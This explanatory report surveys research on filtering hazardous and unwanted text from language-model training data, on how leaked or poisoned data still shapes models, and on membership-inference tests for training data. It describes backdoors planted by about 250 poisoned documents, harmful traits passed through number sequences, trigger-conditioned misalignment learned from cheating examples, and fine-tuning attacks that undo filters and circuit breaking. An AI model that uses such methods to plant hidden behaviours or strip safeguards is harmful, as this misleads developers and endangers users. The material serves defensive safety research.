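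The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens from a final mixture with more science and more examples of instructions. They replaced the documents they removed so that every model trained on the same amount of text. Guessing would score 25% on both biothreat tests.

| Filter | Biothreat test, choosing among listed answers | Biothreat test, each answer scored separately | General knowledge and language, average of four tests |
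|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with classifier in the final phase only | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when they couldn't compare the answer choices, but kept half or more of the unfiltered model's lead over chance when they could. Some of that remaining lead may come from knowledge that got past the filter, and some from skill at multiple-choice tests. On the original version of WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers had already dropped questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, but subtler clues may remain.

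The general scores show little harm, and the apparent gains probably don't mean much. Most of the rise in the average comes from one test, in which the model has to give the last word of a passage. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, the model whose training data was filtered only with the keyword list lost 1.7 percentage points.

The researchers then tried to teach the models what the filter had kept out by fine-tuning them (training them further) on papers about the target topics, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

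An attacker who can run 10,000 training steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data would be harder to get than computing power, noting that the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to build. But WMDP's papers came from a public archive, and an attacker wouldn't need to write a new test.

Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the relevant information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. Filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using it, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

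A model that has learned nothing about growing a virus could still use a virologist's notes if a search tool found them. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with that tool could read the notes directly, which limits how much the model adds. The model could still help a beginner who can find the notes but can't follow them.

Even with the classifier, the filter also removed a lot of harmless text, including a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, an article about a basketball tournament that ended early because of Covid, and a programming question about protecting .NET code. The researchers had deliberately set a very low threshold, 0.0105, which removed 5.0% of the documents in the final mixture. A threshold of 0.5 removed only 2.0%.

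### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter must keep or remove a whole page, even if only two sentences are unwanted. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, show how often this matters, using medicine as the unwanted subject. About 77% of the documents they examined contained some medical tokens, but their document classifier flagged only 18% of documents as medical, so at least 59% would stay in with some medical text. Only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so the filter also removed a lot of other text.

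A model can learn a surprising amount from short passages. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, some of which contained a few words of French, and researchers could get it to produce basic French.

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too small to show any dangerous abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, much as a developer might want to remove weapons knowledge while keeping the rest of the science.

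To label individual tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 features related to medicine and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a classifier that needs less compute on these labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token, since a word like "virus" can refer to a pathogen or a malicious program.

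The researchers tested two ways of using the labels. With masking, the model can read the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. They estimated that an unfiltered model could match the largest model trained with token removal using less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and the largest model trained with document filtering using about one thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size.

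That measure may exaggerate the effect of masking, because masking directly prevents the model from being trained to predict medical words. But the largest filtered models also scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering. When the researchers asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking gave the cause as "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media". On open-ended questions like this, token filtering made correct answers 10 times rarer according to the paper's text, and up to 20 times rarer according to its chart.

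Mistakes in the labels weaken the filter quickly. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. They simulated worse classifiers by randomly flipping some of its decisions. Flipping 5% of them raises the error rate to

1 − (0.89 × 0.95) − (0.05 × 0.11) = 14.9%

They found that even small increases like this made filtering much less effective, while further errors mattered less once the classifier was poor. Developers can partly make up for a weak classifier by lowering the threshold. This also removes more useful text, but larger models can learn the wanted subjects from what remains.

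Filtering also has to start early. When the researchers left the first 40% of training unfiltered, the effect was about ten times weaker. A developer who discovers a leak halfway through training can't fully correct it by cleaning the remaining data.

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know a subject to recognize questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The objection therefore seems to apply to some kinds of filtering more than others, at least for models of this size.

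### What AI companies disclose about their filters

In an experiment published as *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from its own pretraining data. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested their classifiers on answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to dangerous and harmless science questions. Sonnet itself, given written instructions on what to flag, was the best classifier, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

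Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so Chen and colleagues used the small classifier and tried adding Sonnet as a second check. The small classifier alone worked, but models trained on the doubly checked data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the model-written test documents, so a high F1 score on artificial examples may be a poor guide to a filter's recall in practice.

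With the best filter, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while general abilities did not drop significantly. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over chance. In *Deep Ignorance*, the keyword list removed 46% of a different model's lead over chance on the full WMDP-Bio test. The comparison is only rough because the two experiments used different models and questions.

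A member of Anthropic's safeguards staff later explained why the company didn't pursue filtering as its main defence against chemical and biological misuse. Removing only text directly about weapons had relatively small effects on what models could do, and taking out enough biology and chemistry to have a substantial effect would probably have made the models much less useful for science.

OpenAI has disclosed less about its results. Its *gpt-oss* model card says that it filtered the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models with the CBRN filters it had used for GPT-4o, focusing on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI also roughly halved the weight of several biology data sets. Lower weighting reduces how much biology a model is trained on, but doesn't reliably exclude any particular fact, especially one that appears in many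 documents.

OpenAI has also changed how it describes its filters. The *GPT-5* system card says the company's classifiers and moderation tool "help prevent" the use of harmful or sensitive content. The *GPT-5.6* system card says the classifiers "help prevent or reduce" that use, which is a fairer description because the filters miss some of their targets. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files) among the tools it may use against illegal content, but gives no figures for how much they removed or missed.

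In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed statements by several leading developers that mentioned filtering harmful content. None of the developers gave precise details about what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told a reporter that the large companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it" (Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). She put their secrecy down to competition and worries about copyright.

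Exclusion can also fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, along with a critical review it had asked one of them to write. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the review noted that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The mechanism may not have been a content filter, but even a good classifier can't keep material out if the developer doesn't apply its decisions to the final data set.

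### Why unwanted text gets through

If the definition of a classifier's target has gaps, the classifier will have them too. Rathi and Radford counted virology and disease as medicine but left out public health, epidemiology, pregnancy and childcare. By those rules, a page about infections during pregnancy could be labelled as medicine or not. Labellers will then mark similar pages differently, and a classifier trained on their labels will be unreliable on those pages.

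The definition also usually describes a subject rather than the ability the developer wants to remove. A general guide to keeping cell cultures free of contamination might help someone grow a virus even if the guide never mentions viruses. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential text could pass their classifier for this reason. They suggest that developers could instead estimate how much each piece of training data contributes to an unwanted ability and filter on that estimate.

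Dual-use text, which can serve both good and harmful purposes, is hard to filter even with a clear definition. The same sentence in the virologist's notes might help both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker, so no threshold can keep one use and remove the other. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and explores confining such knowledge to parts of the model that can be deleted. It warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either method to separate.

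O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English, and they suspect that this led it to remove harmless translation exercises, including one about drought monitoring. Filtering designed for English can also miss material it is meant to remove. A Portuguese translation of the virologist's notes would never reach the classifier if it contained fewer than two terms from the English keyword list. Scientific names that are the same in both languages might bring it up to two, but that would be partly luck.

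The same problem can affect code and tables. A spreadsheet of growth conditions might contain abbreviations and numbers but few listed terms, and a script might carry out a calculation without describing its purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, the test documents that a filter should catch were mostly papers and rewritten versions of them, so the keyword list's high recall there is weak evidence that it works on other formats. The list could also miss informal writing, since a blogger may use laboratory slang instead of the technical term.

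Filters may also work better against knowledge than against behavioral tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with two studies in which researchers filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model has to learn a scientific fact from a fairly small set of documents, which a filter can remove, but needs no precise knowledge to be rude or willing to help with crimes.

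Some traits can spread through data with no visible connection to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely numerical and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. After training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

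The researchers also generated number sequences with a model they had trained to behave harmfully, then trained a second model on them. The second model picked up some of the harmful behaviour, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A content filter would not catch these sequences, because they contain no harmful statements. Slight statistical patterns in the first model's choice of numbers carry the trait.

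The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different base models, so ordinary web text is unlikely to carry traits in this way. Text from a developer's own earlier models could more plausibly do so. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some of GPT-6 Astra's training data, but it says Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, which should make such transfer less likely.

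Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so the problem extends beyond number sequences.

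## How much leakage undoes an exclusion

Every measure described so far lets some target documents through, and how much that matters depends on what the developer wants to prevent. In the classifier example, a filter with 98% recall left 200,000 of 10 million target documents in the data. A developer who only wants a model to be weak at medicine might accept that, but one worried about sabotage might consider 250 documents too many.

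Leaked text can affect a model in at least three ways. Its knowledge of a broad subject usually grows with the amount of text about that subject. It can learn a planted behaviour from a small, roughly fixed number of documents, however much other text it trains on. It can also sometimes work out a fact from documents that nobody meant to exclude.

### Knowledge that grows with the amount of text

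Researchers often measure what a model knows about a subject by its loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text on that subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models of four sizes on Wikipedia and fitted the curve

loss = α × C^(−β)

where C is the computing power used in training and α and β are constants. Early training lowers the loss much more than later training does.

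Suppose the loss on one subject depends in the same way on the amount of text about it, with β = 0.1. Removing half of that text would raise the loss by 7%. Removing 90% would raise it by 26%, removing 99% by 58%, and removing 99.9% would roughly double it. The curve can't hold down to zero text, but it shows how a filter that removes nearly all the text on a subject can still leave a model with a fair grasp of it.

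A similar curve describes how junk text damages a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and found that prediction error on clean text rose roughly in proportion to εᵃ. They prove that a should be 2 under standard smoothness assumptions, so a 1% share would do a hundredth of the damage of a 10% share. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so a trial on a small model is a poor guide to how much junk a large one will tolerate.

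Recall of individual facts can rise more abruptly as their share of the training data grows. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the mixture, but recalled about 80% of them when the share was 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times at a 20% share.

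Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model reduces its loss most by learning common patterns, so it stores a fact only when the fact appears often enough to be worth the capacity. Larger models have lower thresholds, so a leak that seems harmless in a small test model may not be harmless in the final one. The shares in these experiments are far larger than any plausible leak, but they were spread over hundreds of thousands of people. The models memorized more when the researchers used fewer biographies and repeated each one more often. By the same logic, a hundred copies of the virologist's notes should teach a model more about his method than a hundred pages on different viruses.

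The size of the whole training set matters too. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training data up to 256 times each. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the larger set memorized the same text less well. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training. A model may well forget an exact sentence but keep a general grasp of medicine, which would reconcile this result with Rathi and Radford's finding that leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made filtering about ten times weaker.

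### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues tried to make missed documents less harmful. Their method, selective gradient masking, stores knowledge of the target subject in a small part of the model and then deletes that part. It works like this:

1. Reserve a few components in each layer for the target subject. In one experiment these were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units.
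2. When a document has a target label, let it change only the reserved components.
3. When a document is confidently labelled harmless, switch the reserved components off, so that the model learns to manage without them.
4. Train normally on all documents whose label is missing or uncertain.
5. After training, set the reserved components to zero.

The fourth step concerns leaked documents, target documents that were not labelled. Once the reserved components have begun to specialize, these documents also mostly change those components, so the final step deletes most of what the model learned from them.

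The researchers tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject and hiding the labels of a growing share of the Spanish stories. With plain filtering, even a few missed stories noticeably improved the model's Spanish. With masking, its Spanish improved much more slowly as more stories were missed, and when 1% were missed, the result was close to that of a perfect filter. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000.

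They then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter dropped articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much of the full computing budget an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model on each kind of text.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General topics |
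|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models did better on general topics because other text replaced what the filters removed. An unfiltered model trained with 5% of the computing power still learns some biology, and for a very large model 5% could be a lot. Masking lowered that figure to about 1%, but it also modestly reduced general knowledge and reduced knowledge of related sciences more.

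In a test of relearning, the masked model needed about as much new biology text as the strictly filtered one to match the unfiltered model. A model treated after training with a common method for removing knowledge needed only a seventh as much. But these models were very small, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, so we don't yet know whether masking would remove a dangerous ability from a large model.

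### Training against the unwanted subject

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with training that makes the model worse at the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. Glarou and Jaggi first removed documents from a web data set, starting with the most medical, until 20% of its tokens were gone. They trained on the rest as usual, but after every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making that text less likely under the model. They call this suppression.

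To simulate an attacker, they then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data did.

| Model size (parameters) | Tokens needed after filtering | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million |
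| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, an attacker needed only about 100,000 tokens to undo filtering, roughly the length of a novel. Suppression raised that amount about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, which is still only 0.01% of the text the model originally trained on.

This is an alarming result for filtering, but I would be wrong to read it as a full recovery of medical knowledge.

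Matching the unfiltered model on PubMed is a fairly weak test, because the attacked model had just been trained on PubMed papers and the unfiltered model had not. Some of the gain may come from learning the papers' style. When measured by accuracy on biothreat questions instead, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted attacks that used about 300 million tokens.

Until the end of a longer attack, the suppressed models did worse on medical questions than the models that were only filtered. The experiment also adds text after training, so it doesn't show how much leaked text would have the same effect during training.

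Suppression depends on the classifier as much as filtering does. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns from it normally, and suppression helps only if the effect spreads beyond the documents it uses. If the classifier wrongly flags a useful document, the developer may train the model against it. At the largest size, suppression left general text almost unaffected but made the model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did.

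### Planted behaviours and the 250 documents

Documents written to sabotage a model can be much more potent than ordinary leaked pages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many such documents it takes. They tried to give models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. They chose a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger.

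The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 backdoor documents in each training set. The larger models also trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. With 100 documents the backdoor failed, but with 250 it worked at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

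The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the backdoor worked about as well as before.

This seems to conflict with *Hubble*, in which Wei and colleagues found that a larger training set did dilute the inserted text. One possible reason is that they compared models of the same size, while Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size along with the data, and larger models learn from fewer examples. Producing gibberish after a trigger is also much simpler to learn than the exact wording of a biography.

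It's unclear how far the figure of 250 applies to current models. Beam trained on about 90 times as much text as the largest model in the study, and more complicated behaviours may require more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German.

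Some evidence suggests that later training can weaken the effect of leaked material. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted text favouring one company over its rival, then trained them to follow instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the largest kept less than 15%.

But more clean text doesn't always help. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that all contained the name Michael. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from the ordinary model, written for other users, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

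Their explanation is that the first set gave the model no way to tell whether German was linked to the name or to the task of listing numbers. The clean lists showed that the task alone didn't require German, so the model linked German to the name. Clean examples had a similar effect on a more worrying trait. In a model trained on examples of cheating, they raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only under the instruction that had accompanied the cheating examples.

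These experiments involved fine-tuning small models, and ordinary web data may behave differently. But they show that a developer can test a suspicious batch of data on its own, see no effect, and still get a backdoor after mixing it with clean data.

### Facts that a model can work out

Even a perfect filter removes only the documents that state or discuss a fact, and other documents may contain hints. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can combine such hints. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no training example said so. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a single short distance couldn't reveal the answer.

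When asked which city the name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average across five hidden cities. It could also often choose a typical local food, which required working out the country first. The distances were not in its prompt and it wrote out no reasoning, so it must have combined the distances during training.

In another task, models were trained on individual coin flips and had to learn the coin's bias. Distinguishing a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so any single document provided little evidence of the bias. The researchers could identify the coin from the models' answers in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

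The models did poorly on harder tasks, such as identifying a mixture of two mathematical functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested, and current models are far more capable than either.

Later work has found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to make risky choices and could then report that they were risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that could describe its code as insecure. These experiments also used specially made data, so they don't show that a model could recover a missing laboratory method from a filtered web archive.

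In the Wikipedia experiment, removing medicine, chemistry and earth science along with biology reduced the model's knowledge of biology barely more than removing biology alone. This is a little evidence that small models don't work out much of an excluded subject from related ones, though larger models might.

### Search tools

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use information in the prompt, so a search tool can supply what training left out. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness, and they see removing knowledge as one of several layers of defence.

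A company running a chatbot can block certain searches or filter the results, but it can't do that for an open-weight model on someone else's computer, where the user chooses the tools.

Search matters less for some other exclusions. A publisher who refuses training but allows search may be glad to have a chatbot find its articles. If the excluded material is test questions, an examiner can turn off web access during the test.

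### Which purposes can tolerate a leak

The number of documents that a 1% leak lets through depends on how many there are to exclude. If a collection has 10 million documents to exclude, 100,000 remain, which is 400 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. A filter would need recall above 99.9975% to leave fewer than 250.

Developers who filter out spam or badly written text can usually tolerate a 1% leak, because the little harm it does is spread over the whole model. The same leak may be acceptable to a developer who wants a model to be weaker at a broad subject or slower to relearn it, but it's too much for one who needs the model to know almost nothing about the subject.

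For test questions, the effect of a 1% leak depends on what the 1% is a share of. If 10 questions from a 1,000-question test leak, memorizing them can raise the score by at most one percentage point. But if 1% of the web pages quoting the test remain in the training data, those pages could include every question several times over.

A few hundred leaked documents are too many when a small amount of text can do the harm by itself. Planted backdoors are the clearest case, and a dangerous method that fits on one page is probably another, especially if most of the leaked documents are copies of that page. Personal data can also do harm in small amounts. A larger training set makes a model less likely to memorize a password, but reproducing the password once is enough to harm its owner.

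When a site owner has refused training and a developer has promised to leave out every page from the site, a single leaked page breaks that promise, even if the model learned nothing from it.

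## Testing a finished model for excluded data

Site owners can rarely check a developer's training data for their own pages, but they can often query the finished model. Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for models that sort data into categories. One of the paper's data sets came from hospital discharges, where merely being in the data can reveal something private.

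### Scores and thresholds

Most tests of language models start from the loss. For a text of L tokens, it is

loss = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

where each p is the probability the model gave to that token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the loss is 1.54.

Training a model on a text lowers its loss on that text, but so does anything that makes the text easy to predict, such as stock phrases. Many tests therefore compare the loss with that of a reference model, ideally one that was not trained on the text. If the reference model gives the second token a probability of only 0.05 and the other two the same probabilities as the tested model, its loss is 1.77. The text's score is the reference model's loss minus the tested model's, or 1.77 − 1.54 = 0.23. The test classifies the text as training data if the score is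 above a chosen threshold.

Researchers often summarize a test's success by its AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. But a test meant to support an accusation must rarely flag unseen text, and a good AUC doesn't guarantee that. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate (the share of training texts flagged) at a threshold where the test flags at most 1% of unseen texts.

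### How well the tests work

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests for whether a document was in a model's training data, using models with up to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection with a separate set of held-out documents for comparison. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 (0.5 is chance) on any type of text except computer code. One reason is that the models were trained on most documents only about once, among billions of other tokens. Another is that unseen documents overlap with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in the held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared there.

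Earlier studies had reported much better results, mostly because of how they chose their texts. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words, without using a language model. It identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. The best published membership test identified 43.2% at the same error rate.

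Das and colleagues beat the published results on all eight benchmarks they examined. Even papers written a month apart differed detectably. Research papers from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a file name used for a March conference deadline. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences of this kind in most of the recent benchmarks it checked.

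*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using models whose developers had published the shuffled order of the training data. For a version of each model saved partway through training, it compared text already used in training with text that came later in the order. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the six tests did significantly better than chance.

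These tests use little compute, so they may fail only because they are weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one that uses far more. They trained over 4,000 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of web documents. They could then compare the tested model's loss on any document in the pool with the losses of reference models that were trained on it and reference models that were not.

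The best AUC was 0.699 when each test used 128 reference models and models trained for one pass through the data, with 20 training tokens per parameter (a standard rule for using computing power efficiently). Under the same conditions, the AUC for the largest model, with 1 billion parameters, was 0.553. Detection could be easier under other conditions. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC reached 0.753 when the model trained on about 1 million documents instead of 7 million, and 0.797 when it went through the full set ten times.

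Another benchmark, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), gave somewhat better results, at least for some kinds of text. It ran 18 tests on the open OLMo 2 models after matching training texts and unseen texts for vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. Two tests reached the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size. Its AUC was only 0.59 on text from the main training phase, but curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect and raised the average. The result therefore doesn't really conflict with the near-chance scores of Wang and colleagues.

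### One document against a collection

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the best controlled experiment so far, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They matched new documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, with the chosen documents inserted. The developer's original model had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it showed almost exactly what the model would have been like without them.

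Training on a document once made its tokens about 2% more likely on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is real. But the gains varied so much between documents that the test was poor at judging a single one. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 3.8% of the inserted documents, or 8.8% with an adjustment for the noise in each document's score.

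If someone used the 3.8% version to screen 100,000 documents, 200 of which were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 8 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the rest.

Setting a separate threshold for each source helped with short, formulaic text. The test then caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, but only 5.5% of research papers. Extra copies also helped, and the test caught 79% of papers that the researchers had inserted eight times, though that figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

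A collection is much easier to detect than a single document because random variation averages out across documents. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues had already argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference works on language models only when it combines many documents. Banaei and colleagues measured how many matched pairs a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That number depends heavily on the reference model.

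| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| The model as it was before the final 50 billion tokens | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The original model, identical except for the insertions | 0.767 | 13 |

Without a reference model, the loss alone gave an AUC of 0.519. A newspaper has far more than 87 articles, so these numbers look encouraging for publishers. But the newspaper would also need comparable articles that the developer certainly didn't use, and if the model is closed, it would have no access to an earlier version or a retrained copy for comparison.

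### Why a high score doesn't prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that no test of this kind can give convincing evidence against a commercial model. Anyone who accuses a developer of training on a text has to show that the score would be very unlikely if the model had been trained without it. That requires knowing how a model trained without the text would score it. Outsiders can't train such a model because they have neither the data nor the recipe, and it would cost far too much.

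The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that the model can't have seen and count the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues point out that the error rate for those texts can differ from the rate for the text being tested. Suppose that models trained without the virologist's notes would, by chance, give the notes an unusually low loss half the time, but would never do so for the other texts. Counting false alarms on the other texts would give an error rate of zero, although the true rate for the notes is 50%.

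Choosing better comparison texts solves only part of the problem. An accuser could compare articles published just before the developer's cut-off date with articles published just after it, but that limits the test to a narrow window. The stated date can also be inaccurate, and the developer may have collected a particular site much earlier.

An author could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts. But publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data included encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan fiction about him.

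Banaei and colleagues' experiment supports this argument. Training the model on some research papers also made papers they had not inserted about 4% more likely, nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper. When they compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly concluded more than 99.9% of the time that the papers had been in the training data. Adding more papers would not fix this, since they would all share the same bias.

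The same experiment also shows a limit to this argument, because a retrained reference did almost as well as the exact one, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain a fully open model such as OLMo 2 without a given text. The developer of a closed model could retrain its model too, but a developer or auditor with access to the data can search it directly. For everyone else, a high score may be a good reason to ask for the training records, but its error rate is unknown.

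A high score also doesn't establish that the model trained on the tested text itself. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag unseen examples that closely resemble training examples. They describe an auditor who presents such a test in court and a defendant who discredits it by showing how often it flags these similar examples. If the model trained on a forum post quoting half of the virologist's notes, the notes might well score high even though the developer had excluded his blog.

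### Planting random text before collection

An author can get a valid error rate by supplying the randomness himself. Zhang and colleagues set out the method, which builds on earlier work on privacy testing:

1. Before publishing, generate a large set of random strings of the same kind.
2. Pick one at random and plant it in the text, for example in page code that browsers don't display. Keep the others secret.
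3. When the model comes out, compute its loss on every string and rank them from lowest to highest.

If the model never trained on the planted string, it has no way to favour that string over the others. The chance that the string ranks among the first k of N candidates is then at most

p = k / N

Suppose the virologist generates 1,000 strings, plants one and finds that it has the lowest loss. Then p = 1/1,000 = 0.001. If it ranks 30th, p = 0.03. If it ranks 400th, p = 0.4, and he has learned almost nothing.

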